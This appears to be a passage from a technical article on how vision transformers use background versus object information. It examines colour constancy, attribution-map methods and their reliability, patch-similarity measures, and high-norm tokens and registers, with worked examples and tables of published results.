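| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 88.7% | 97.5% |
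| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| DINOv2, smallest version | 74.8% | 91.8% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 83.2% | 91.3% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 74.4% | 97.3% |

The polygons' backgrounds are also uniform, while a street or forest has many colours and no obvious single colour name. The gap between object and background therefore depends on the images as well as the network, and neither study is enough to estimate its size for photographs in general.

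A probe also does not show which information a classifier uses, as Huang and Chang's shape-counting experiment demonstrated. CLIP's image vectors may well contain an object's colour in a form that a probe can read, even though CLIP still calls a lemon purple when it compares the image with sentences.

### Shadows, highlights and ambiguous cars

In practical colour recognition, poor lighting can matter more than a distracting background. *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (Orrú, Foggiatto et al., 2026) studied 24,945 images from police cameras in the Brazilian state of Paraná. The best system combined three classifiers built on DINOv3-Large, a vision transformer. It sorted 94.6% of vehicles correctly into 13 categories, but its accuracy averaged over the categories was only 79.7% because it did worse on rare colours.

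Two annotators examined all 785 errors from three of the ten test runs. They classed 459 as ambiguous because the image didn't contain enough evidence to determine the colour, and 326 as model errors because a person could have worked it out. The model errors were mostly grey cars classified as black and silver cars classified as white, often because of shadows, highlights or low contrast. Many ambiguous cases involved grey and silver, or vehicles registered as multicoloured that looked white from the camera's position. The correct labels came from official vehicle documents, so a label could be right even if the image wasn't enough to confirm it.

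The division into ambiguous cases and model errors is uncertain. The annotators agreed on 73.6% of the errors, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.35. This implies that they would have agreed on about 59% by chance. They also weren't looking for errors in which the model named the background's colour, so the study doesn't show how many there were.

Orrú and colleagues tested the background's influence indirectly by blurring everything except the vehicle. Accuracy averaged over the categories rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, a small change given that the standard deviation between test runs was more than four points. Blurring removes detail but largely preserves the colours of the road and the surrounding buildings, so the experiment doesn't show how accuracy would change without those colours.

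### How the surroundings help

There is a good reason to keep those colours. A camera records the product of the light falling on a surface and the share of it that the surface reflects. For each colour channel k (red, green or blue),

$$c_k = r_k\, l_k$$

where c is the recorded value, r the surface's reflectance and l the light. The recorded value alone can't separate the other two.

Suppose a white car reflects 0.9 of the light in every channel and stands under an orange street lamp with red, green and blue values of 1, 0.6 and 0.3. The camera records 0.9, 0.54 and 0.27. An orange car with those reflectances produces the same values in white light, so the two cars look the same in pictures cropped to the paint.

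A grey road next to the car makes it possible to tell whether the orange comes from the car or the light. If the road reflects 0.4 in every channel, the camera records 0.4, 0.24 and 0.12 for it under the street lamp. Dividing the car's values by the road's gives 2.25 in all three channels, so the car is white or grey. In white light, the road would measure 0.4 in every channel, and dividing the same car values by 0.4 would give 2.25, 1.35 and 0.675, which is orange. People make similar corrections, an ability called colour constancy. The correction fails if the road isn't grey.

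Wrongly correcting for the colour of the light causes a different error from copying the background. A model that mistakes green surroundings for a sign of green light should discount green and judge the object to be less green than it is. The model that Fan and colleagues tested did the opposite when it called a blue digit "green", so a correction for the light can't easily explain that error.

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, tested how changing the surroundings affects colour recognition. They trained small convolutional networks to identify the surface colour of an object floating in a computer-generated room, choosing among 1,600 colour samples. The light varied between images, and six patches of fixed colour hung on the back wall. Under four new lights, the networks' median accuracy was 80%, but it fell to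 40% without the six patches. When the researchers placed the object in a room lit by a different light, the median was 0%, although many answers were still close to the correct colour. Removing the room reduced accuracy to about the level of networks trained under only one light, whose median was also 0%.

The networks had never seen an object in an empty black space, which could explain part of the loss. But in the wrongly lit rooms, errors grew with the difference between the room's light and the object's (correlation 0.59). Unfamiliarity alone wouldn't produce that pattern, so the networks must have been using the room to estimate the light.

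People depend on the surroundings in much the same way. Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, compared a convolutional network with 20 people who had looked for a grey lizard among coloured ones in virtual reality. The researchers made one cue about the lighting misleading at a time. Their performance index is 100% when someone chooses the lizard with the correct surface colour, and 0% when they choose the one that sends the same light to the eye as the original. The table shows the change in the index, averaged over an indoor and an outdoor scene.

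| What no longer followed the light | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Surface directly under the lizard | −19.1 points | −16.6 points |
| Brightest area | −4.7 points | −5.7 points |
| Average colour of the scene, changed by adding objects | −18.4 points | −50.6 points |
| Average colour of the scene, changed by recolouring surfaces | −74.3 points | −82.8 points |

The network's score with added objects is unreliable because its estimates for the different lizards were so close that small differences could change the index greatly. Otherwise, its losses resemble people's. Both the network and people did worst when the researchers recoloured the whole scene, so a large change in judged colour after such an edit isn't necessarily a fault unique to neural networks.

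Neither of these networks is a vision transformer, but vision transformers do encode the colour of the light. Bianco trained a linear layer to estimate this colour from the output of frozen networks, using 568 photographs. The median error was 2.3 degrees for ViT-L/16 and 2.9 for ResNet-18, compared with about 1.4 for the best methods designed for the task. As with the other probes, this doesn't show that the transformer uses that information to judge an object's colour.

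Evidence about the lighting can become a shortcut if photographs of one class tend to share a colour cast. For a model that has to name colours, however, removing the background patches completely with a hard mask would discard this evidence along with any distracting colours. Blurring the background, as Orrú and colleagues did, preserves much of the evidence about the lighting.

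## What attribution maps show and how far they can be trusted

Attribution maps are popular because they require only a trained network and an ordinary photograph. They are heat maps of the regions that supposedly mattered most to the network's prediction. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlights the water but not the bird, a background shortcut seems likely. How reliable that inference is depends on how the method computes the map.

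### From attention weights to a map

The simplest map uses the last layer's raw attention weights. The method averages them over the heads and takes the class token's row, which holds the weight the class token gives to each token. It drops the class token's weight on itself, arranges the other 196 weights in the 14 by 14 grid of patches, and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

By the last layer, however, each token contains a mixture from the whole image, so a weight on a token isn't a weight on the patch it started from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Each layer adds the result of self-attention to what the token already held. Rollout approximates this by averaging the layer's attention matrix A_l, itself an average over the heads, with the identity matrix I, which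 would leave every token unchanged. It then multiplies the results for all L layers:

$$\hat A_l = 0.5A_l + 0.5I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots \hat A_1$$

The multiplication takes the product of the weights along each path by which information could travel from a patch to the class token, then adds up these products for each patch. The map is the class token's row of the final matrix.

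Rollout ignores the value vectors and the small network that processes each token, and it assumes that each token's old and new content always count equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the tokens change. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out that rollout produces the same map for every class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gets one map for both answers. Rollout also can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

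Their own method adds gradients, which measure how much the score of a chosen class would change if an attention weight increased slightly. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, simplified it into the relevance map that many later studies use. For each layer, the method computes

$$\bar A_l = \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big[(\nabla A_l \odot A_l)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A_l R$$

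Here ∇A_l holds the gradients of the class score, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. R starts as the identity matrix because each token contains only its own patch before the first layer. After the last layer, the class token's row of R is the map.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two layers with one head each, and three tokens: the class token, an object patch showing a cow, and a background patch showing grass. In that order, the attention weights in the first layer are

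$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4\\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, only the class token's row matters, because the classifier uses only that token's final state. Let that row be (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Raw attention then gives the object patch 0.25 and the background patch 0.5, so the background has 67% of the weight on patches.

For rollout, averaging with the identity matrix turns the second-layer row into (0.625, 0.125, 0.25) and the first-layer matrix into

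$$\hat A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05\\ 0.05 & 0.25 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

Their product is about (0.394, 0.300, 0.306), which puts the background's share at 51%.

The relevance map also needs gradients. Suppose that, with the attention weights held fixed, the score for "cow" doesn't depend on the grass. The background token helps in the second layer only because it picked up information about the cow in the first. The first-layer gradients for attention to the object patch might then be 1 from the class token, 0.5 from the object token and 1 from the background token, and 0 everywhere else. In the second layer, let the gradients be 2 for the object token, 1 for the background token and 0 for the class token itself.

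Multiplying gradients by weights gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 for attention to the object in the first layer, and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for the class token's row in the second. After the first layer,

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0\\ 0 & 1.4 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second layer adds half of the object's row and half of the background's row to the class token's row:

$$(1,\,0.4,\,0) + 0.5\,(0,\,1.4,\,0) + 0.5\,(0,\,0.5,\,1) = (1,\,1.35,\,0.5)$$

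The background's share is now 0.5/1.85, or 27%. This is closer than the other two maps to the correct share, which is zero. The remaining error comes from the 1 in the bottom right corner of R, which amounts to assuming that the background token's original content matters whenever the token does.

### What maps have shown about backgrounds

The supplement to *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) shows relevance maps for several errors by vision transformers. One network classified a bagel as a horse chestnut, which the researchers attribute to leaves in the background. Another misclassified a racket in a kitchen as a strainer and a grasshopper among rocks as a rock crab. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate errors that disappeared after they used the maps in training.

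The maps make the explanations plausible but don't prove them. For instance, a racket's strings look like the mesh of a strainer, so the network might have mistaken the racket for a strainer even on a tennis court. Finding out would require testing the network on the same racket against a different background.

### Removing one token at a time

A vision transformer can process an image with some of its patches missing, because self-attention works on any number of tokens. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used this to make maps by deletion instead of estimating influence from attention weights. They ran the network on the full image, then once more for each patch with that patch's token removed. If ŷ is the original probability of the correct label and ŷ₋ₖ the probability without token k, the token's influence is

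$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$$

When patches are painted over, the network may react to the paint. Removing the tokens instead avoids this problem. Kang and colleagues show examples in which ResNet-50 classified a partly masked panda as a soccer ball and a partly masked corgi as a doormat. Vision transformers still classified the same pictures correctly when the masked tokens were left out.

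To measure how much influence lies outside the object, the researchers compare the tokens with the object's bounding box. Their Token Spuriosity Index has two versions, one for averages and one for maximums:

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean influence outside the box}}{\text{mean influence inside the box}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest influence outside the box}}{\text{largest influence inside the box}}$$

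Kang and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation, but M-TSI, which compares maximum influences, and A-TSI, which compares averages, can fall on opposite sides of 1. Suppose the most influential token outside the object's box is on a watermark, and removing it lowers the probability by 0.06, while removing the most influential token inside the box lowers it by 0.04. M-TSI is then 1.5. If the average influence is 0.002 outside the box and 0.01 inside, A-TSI is 0.2.

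The three networks tested had the same ViT-B/16 architecture but were trained differently. One was trained on labels, one with DINO (a method that learns without labels) and one as a masked autoencoder (MAE). The images came from the ImageNet validation set, excluding 11,221 whose boxes covered more than 160 of the 196 patches. All three networks classified 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and at least one network got the other 12,458 wrong. The table gives the mean values.

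| Images | Index | Trained on labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three networks correct | M-TSI | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| At least one network wrong | M-TSI | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| All three networks correct | A-TSI | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| At least one network wrong | A-TSI | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The clearest result is that training affects which tokens are influential. On images that all three models classified correctly, DINO had much lower values than the other two, so its influential tokens were more often on the object.

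Kang and colleagues also conclude that misclassified images involve more spurious features, but the evidence for this is weaker. M-TSI is higher on those images for all three networks, but A-TSI is slightly lower for two of them. Influence is also defined by the probability of the correct label, so on a misclassified image the index describes which patches supported that label, not which ones led the network to the wrong answer.

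Object size also affects the index. For correctly classified images, the label-trained network's M-TSI averaged 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 patches and 0.51 when it covered 121 to 160. Networks may well rely more on context when the object is small. But a small box also leaves many more tokens outside it than inside, and the largest of 170 random values tends to exceed the largest of 26, so part of the increase would appear even if influence were unrelated to the object.

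### Which classes have high values, and why

Among correctly classified images, the classes "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest average M-TSI for every network. For the label-trained network, the values were 4.99, 3.84 and 3.35. Rapeseed, basketball and volleyball also appeared in more than one network's top ten.

Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred images with high values and found several recurring causes:

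- The object is tiny. A ping-pong ball may occupy a single patch, so the network has to infer it from the rest of the scene.
- Another object usually appears with it, such as the players in photographs of sports equipment.
- The bounding boxes are inconsistent. In one rapeseed image the box covers a few plants, and in another it covers the whole field.
- Two classes show nearly the same thing. Images labelled "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" can be almost identical.

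Only some of these are background shortcuts. If the box covers only a space bar, the rest of the keyboard counts as background, even though a keyboard is excellent evidence of a space bar in any setting. In the rapeseed image, the influential tokens outside the box may show more rapeseed.

Watermarks are a better candidate. In several ImageNet photographs, the most influential tokens covered text printed over the image. M-TSI suits this kind of cue because a few patches are enough to raise its value. The researchers don't report how many images were affected, or whether adding the same watermark to other photographs would change their predicted labels.

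They also fine-tuned three pre-trained vision transformers to classify invasive breast masses in VinDr-Mammo, a collection of mammograms. They treated the whole breast as the relevant region, so the index can't detect a network that uses the wrong part of the breast. The influential tokens were on the breast in some images and outside it in others, for example on fatty tissue of the chest. Tissue outside the breast should not normally decide such a diagnosis, so these images are worth examining more closely. The study shows individual cases and gives no overall rate.

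### Do different maps agree?

Deletion takes 197 runs of the network per image and an attention map takes one, so Kang and colleagues tested whether maps that need less computation would give the same A-TSI. On correctly classified images, A-TSI from attention maps correlated with A-TSI from deletion at 0.81 for DINO, but only at 0.33 for the masked autoencoder and 0.23 for the network trained on labels. For Grad-CAM, the correlations were all below 0.1. Whether an attention map can reasonably replace deletion therefore depends on how the network was trained.

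They also compared the index with a test that adds random noise either to the object or to everything else and measures which lowers the probability of the correct label more. On 4,375 images from 20 classes, the two methods agreed about whether a network relied mainly on the background in 59.5% of cases for the label-trained network, the lowest rate, and 79.5% for DINO, the highest. Both methods change the input, so even direct interventions can disagree about a single image when they remove information in different ways.

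### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers usually judge a map by whether it predicts the effect of changing the image. A deletion test removes the map's highest-ranked regions first, and if the map is good, the network should fail quickly. Removing the lowest-ranked regions first should do little harm for as long as possible. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the highest-ranked regions first, so with a good map the network should recognise the object early. Each test produces a curve, and the area under it is the score.

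Chefer and colleagues ran deletion tests in both directions on ViT-Base, using the ImageNet validation set. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve as a percentage, with maps made for the class the network predicted.

| Map | Lowest-ranked removed first (higher is better) | Highest-ranked removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.6 | 24.0 |
| Attention rollout | 53.1 | 20.1 |
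| Grad-CAM | 41.5 | 34.1 |
| Relevance map (2021 version) | 54.6 | 17.3 |

The relevance map did best, though its lead over rollout was only 1.5 and 2.7 points. Making the map for the correct class instead of the predicted one improved its scores to 55.7 and 16.7, as expected if the map is class-specific. Chefer and colleagues also compared their 2020 version with outlines of the object, and it got 79.7% of pixels correct, compared with 73.5% for rollout. That comparison is less useful here because if a network classifies by the grass, an accurate map should highlight the grass and match the outline badly.

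The original evidence for rollout came from language models. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, then replaced each word with a blank and recorded the effect on the correct answer's probability. In the last layer, the rank correlation between this effect and raw attention was 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout. For a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, they compared raw attention and rollout with gradients instead. The correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, so rollout's success on the first task didn't carry over to the second.

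Newer results also vary between datasets. *What Helps—and What Hurts* tested four methods on ImageNet and found that rollout had the smallest gap between the two deletion curves and BiCAM the largest. The two methods differed more on a two-class task from VOC, another photograph collection, where the gap was 0.15 for rollout and 0.46 for BiCAM. Even so, maps can contain real information about the network. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared transformer-attribution maps with a random ordering of pixels on 2,000 images. For the original vision transformer, the area under the insertion curve was 0.20 higher with the maps than with the random ordering.

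Deletion test scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 with 11 kinds of replacement, including black pixels, blur and noise. The ranking of methods changed greatly with the replacement, and it was similarly unstable in a vision transformer.

They proved that this happens even in a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values. If a pixel has a large weight and a value of zero, setting it to zero changes nothing, so a good map for that test should ignore it. But adding noise to the same pixel can change the score a lot, so a good map for the noise test should rank it highly. Neither map is wrong, because each measures the effect of a different change to the pixel.

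Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside what the network normally sees. The network's response to an almost empty image may be a poor guide to how it handles a complete one. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf took four random photographs and five random labels, and for every combination they found a sparse set of pixels that made a vision transformer predict the random label with over 90% confidence. A set of pixels can therefore be enough to produce a label, such as "gibbon" from a picture of a pinwheel, even if the network didn't use them that way in the full image.

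### Sanity checks

A map can also look convincing because it follows the outlines in the photograph, whatever the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. The second trains another network on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. If the map depends on what the network has learned, it should change substantially in both tests.

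The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, kept producing nearly the same maps. These resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. For some other methods, the values changed but the bird in the original photograph was still visible, so looking at the maps wasn't enough to tell that the weights were random.

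*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weight test depends on the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. The checks are therefore more useful for questioning a map than for ranking attribution methods.

The 2018 study predates vision transformers, but part of the result for rollout can be worked out from its formula. Rollout uses only attention weights, which are all computed before the final classifier, so replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers would ruin the predictions but leave the rollout map unchanged. A relevance map would generally change, because its gradients pass through the classifier.

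### Can maps reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

A deletion test checks whether a map describes the network, but someone looking for shortcuts also needs to know whether the map would reveal one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

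They tested whether each network had learned the shortcut by adding the signal to images from other classes. A network counted as relying on the signal if its prediction switched to the target class for more than 85% of these images, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class. All the networks were convolutional.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, four gradient-based methods usually highlighted it. For networks that relied on the tag, the maps' similarity to an ideal map of the tag alone ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, where 1 is identical. But maps for normal networks, which didn't use the tag, scored 0.41 to 0.81. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal network even scored slightly higher (0.76) than the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the network used it.

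The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the methods revealed it reliably. The blur occupies a definite region, the background, but is much less conspicuous than a tag or stripes. The network might also use the contrast between a sharp dog and a blurred background, in which case a map could highlight the dog.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend each dog classifier on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts gave the faulty networks a median of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without an explanation. The explanations created some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the networks. Among participants who had been told about possible shortcuts, only users of TCAV, which tests for a concept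 chosen in advance, gave a median below 3.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all. The disagreement is about both the methods and how to measure detection. The 2022 user study is still more direct evidence of how people use attribution maps.

### Object information in background tokens

A more basic problem with attribution maps for vision transformers is that a high value at a background position may reflect object information that the model has moved there, as can happen with the high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues found. Raw attention can't distinguish such a token from one that still describes the background. Point-in-Box, which records whether the patch most similar to the class token lies inside the object's bounding box, has the same problem.

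Gradient-based maps filter out attention that doesn't affect the chosen class, which reduced the background's share from 67% to 27% in the worked example. But the gradient only shows that the token at a given position is useful, and the update rule then attributes part of that usefulness to the patch that was originally there. The gradient also measures only the effect of tiny changes to the attention weights, while replacing a lawn with a beach changes the queries, keys and values throughout the network.

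Deleting tokens at the input works better, because each token still contains only its own patch. But deletion also removes a place where the network could have stored information, and softmax redistributes the missing token's weight among the others. Either effect can change the prediction of a network whose output doesn't depend on whether the missing patch showed grass or sand.

Deleting one token at a time can also miss the most typical background shortcut. Suppose a network recognises waterbirds by the water, which covers 120 patches, and any ten of those patches are enough for the prediction. Removing a single patch changes nothing, so each water token gets an influence score of zero even though the prediction depends entirely on water. A watermark covering two patches is much easier to detect. Removing whole regions, as CCI does by blocking clusters of similar patches, solves this particular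 problem.

### From a map to a test

A map is most useful for suggesting which region of an image to change in a test. If several methods highlight the same watermark, or if maps for many images of one class highlight the same kind of scenery, a researcher has a specific hypothesis to test. Finding no such pattern is weaker evidence, because a diffuse or invisible cue may not show up on a map.

The test can follow the one DeGrave and colleagues used for side markers in chest X-rays. For the mammograms, this would mean swapping the chest tissue between images with and without an invasive mass, leaving the breast untouched, then swapping other regions of the same size for comparison. If the diagnosis follows the chest tissue far more often than it follows the other regions, the network depends on what the tissue looks like.

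The reverse test adds the suspected cue to images of other classes, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their hospital tag. If adding a watermark makes the network assign photographs of unrelated objects to the watermark's class, the watermark alone is enough to mislead the network. If it doesn't, the network may still use the watermark together with the object, or the map may have highlighted a position where the network stored other information.

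## Measurements inside the network

Researchers can examine a network's tokens without first turning them into a map. They train small classifiers to identify what information a token contains, compare tokens, or edit them to see whether the prediction changes. Shi and colleagues compared tokens and argued that vision transformers summarise an image mainly through its background patches.

### Patch scores and Point-in-Box

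Their patch score is the cosine similarity between a patch's final token, x_i, and the final class token, c:

$$s_i = \frac{x_i \cdot c}{\lVert x_i \rVert\,\lVert c \rVert}$$

A convolutional network has no class token, so the average of its final vectors over all positions served as the substitute. Point-in-Box is the share of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the object's bounding box. The test used ImageNet validation images with one annotated object each. Registers, explained below, are extra tokens that don't belong to any patch.

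| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| DINO (no labels) | 71.1% | 45.3% | not tested |
| Images paired with text (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

The transformers score 14 to 26 points lower than ResNets with the same kind of training. Part of this gap may come from the measure. In a ResNet, c is the average of the vectors it is compared with, so positions with long vectors pull the average towards themselves. If the object produces the strongest responses, its positions will get high scores almost automatically. A transformer's class token is a separate vector with no built-in link of this kind to the patches.

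### What a random patch would score

Shi and colleagues' main results don't include a chance level, which matters because many ImageNet objects fill most of the picture. A patch chosen at random lands in the box as often as the box's share of the image would suggest. In about 22% of the ImageNet validation images, which Kang and colleagues excluded, the boxes cover more than 160 of the 196 patches. Suppose that those boxes cover 90% of the image on average and that the boxes in all other images cover 30%. A random patch then lands in the box

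$$0.22 \times 0.9 + 0.78 \times 0.3 \approx 43\%$$

of the time, almost exactly as often as the label-trained transformer's highest-scoring patch. The 30% is only an assumption, and the true chance level could be several points higher or lower. But a score of 42.7% may mean that the location of the top patch has little to do with the object, not that the class token favours the background.

The results during training raise the same doubt. Point-in-Box stayed between about 0.42 and 0.44 while the transformer's accuracy rose steadily. Shi and colleagues conclude that information about the object spreads into the background from the start of training. But a network that has barely started training has little information about objects to spread, so its early score of about 0.42 is more likely to reflect chance.

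The masking experiment is better evidence that patch scores are related to the object. Accuracy held up when the researchers masked the highest-scoring patches first, and rose by 1.2% in one case, but it fell sharply when they masked the lowest-scoring patches first. The order wouldn't matter if the scores were unrelated to the object. Masking 70% of the 196 patches leaves 59, enough to preserve an object that covers 40. The lowest-scoring patches must therefore include most of what the network needs. Point-in-Box can miss this pattern because a box also contains background, so a high-scoring patch of grass between a cow's legs counts as a hit.

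### Lazy aggregation

Shi and colleagues call their explanation "lazy aggregation". Image labels don't mark which patches show the object, so self-attention can spread information about the object to background tokens, which usually outnumber the object's own. The class token then represents the image through these background tokens. This hypothesis motivates their remedy, LaSt-ViT, which builds the image summary from selected patches.

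The masking result fits this idea but counts against the stronger claim that the network relies on the background instead of the object. Masking pixels doesn't remove the tokens at those positions, so the network could still have stored information in them.

Similarity also does not show which way the information travelled. Self-attention can pass information in either direction, so a background token may resemble the class token because the class token gathered information from it, or because it gathered information from the class token.

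To test what causes the low scores, Shi and colleagues first trained a Base-sized transformer with patches of 28 by 28 pixels instead of 16 by 16. This reduced the number of patches in a standard image from 196 to 64 and, by their estimate, the proportion of background tokens by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%.

But with a smaller proportion of background tokens, a randomly chosen token would fall on the object more often. If the proportion fell by 10 percentage points, the random hit rate would rise by about 10 points, more than the 8 points observed. If it fell by a tenth, say from 60% to 54%, the random hit rate would rise by 6 points. Most or all of the improvement could therefore have occurred without any change in how the network uses the background. Larger patches also leave the network with fewer tokens to represent fine detail, which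 may explain the loss of accuracy.

In the other experiment, Shi and colleagues used windowed attention, which lets a patch exchange information only with patches in the same small window, in a Small-sized transformer.

| Layers with windowed attention | Accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| Four layers | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| All layers | 63.9% | 59.8% |

The grid of patches stayed the same, so chance can't explain the rise of 9.7 points. This is reasonable evidence that long-range attention affects which tokens resemble the image summary. But windows in every layer also stop the network from comparing distant parts of an object, and the resulting classifier is much less accurate. It may differ from the original in many ways besides where it stores information. Using windows in only four layers barely affected accuracy, but it raised Point-in-Box by just 2 points,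 which is less than the difference of about 6 points between the two unmodified transformers in these experiments.

Neither experiment placed the objects on new backgrounds. A network with a higher Point-in-Box score might therefore depend on scenery as much as before.

### High-norm tokens and registers

The unusually long tokens that Darcet and colleagues discovered are a more specific case of information stored at background positions. They are called high-norm tokens because a vector's length is also called its norm. In the giant version of DINOv2, most tokens had a norm below 100, and Darcet and colleagues counted those above 150 as high-norm. These tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. They tended to replace patches that looked almost identical to their neighbours, where the network loses little by discarding one patch's content.

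To find out what the tokens contained, the researchers trained linear classifiers on one token per image. The table compares high-norm tokens with ordinary patch tokens and the class token.

| What the classifier had to predict | Ordinary token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
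| Aircraft model | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Bird species | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Car model | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A high-norm token from a patch of empty sky can help identify the model of a car elsewhere in the picture, but it contains less information about its patch's position than an ordinary token.

Darcet and colleagues' solution was to add registers to the input, which are tokens with learned starting values that take part in self-attention and are discarded at the end. In networks trained with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2 and from 78.2% to 78.1% for OpenCLIP.

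Jiang and colleagues moved high-norm tokens onto chosen patches by editing a few neurons, to test how this affects the patches' content. They used photographs of objects with misleading words written on them, which can make CLIP name the word instead of the object. CLIP named the misleading word in 50.5% of cases. This fell to 7.5% when the researchers moved the high-norm tokens onto the patches with the text, about the same as when they covered the text (7.6%). A patch therefore loses most of its influence when its token becomes high-norm. If the same happens to a patch of grass, strong attention to its token is not evidence that the network is using the grass.

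Adding registers lowered Point-in-Box by 1.2 points for the label-trained transformer and by 2.2 for OpenCLIP. The DINO transformer has no high-norm tokens, yet its score is almost as low as the others'. Shi and colleagues reasonably conclude that high-norm tokens aren't the main cause of low scores. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) suggests why registers might not help. With registers, the class token can take information from them as well as from the patches, so it may no longer resemble the patches that the information originally came from. In that case, Point-in-Box could fall even if the network's use of the background stayed the same.

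High attention and high norm don't always occur together. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated Darcet and colleagues' analysis on more models. In the large version of DINOv2, they found tokens that attracted a lot of attention from the class token without having unusually high norms. They also found high-norm tokens in some smaller models, including the Base version of OpenCLIP, so model size alone doesn't determine whether these tokens appear.

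### Do high-norm tokens hold information about the image?

Fan and colleagues disagree and conclude that high-norm tokens are mostly redundant placeholders. Using a method called EmbedLens, they studied the patch tokens that a CLIP vision transformer passes to a language model. They averaged the high-norm tokens in each of 1,000 images and compared the averages between images. The cosine similarities were all above 0.99, so the averages pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the image showed. Removing the high-norm tokens before they reached the language model didn't reduce its performance. LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, scored an average of 52.7 with the tokens and 52.8 without them.

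A similarity of 0.99 leaves more room for information than it seems to, because the tokens are so long. Suppose that each one is the sum of a part of length M, which is the same for every image, and an image-specific part of length r. If the image-specific parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other, the cosine similarity between two images is

$$\frac{M^2}{M^2 + r^2}$$

This equals 0.99 when r is about a tenth of M. If a high-norm token is ten times as long as an ordinary one, as in DINOv2, its image-specific part can be as long as an entire ordinary token. A linear classifier can ignore the shared part and use the image-specific part.

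Classifiers do find information there. In DINOv2-Large, Jiang and colleagues could predict the ImageNet class from a high-norm token with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 73.3% from a token near the centre of the image and 85.6% from the class token. Baxevanakis and colleagues found the same pattern in other models:

| Model | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant version | 50.0% | 68.3% |
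| OpenCLIP, Base version | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT-III, Medium version | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, Small version | 55.6% | 57.0% |

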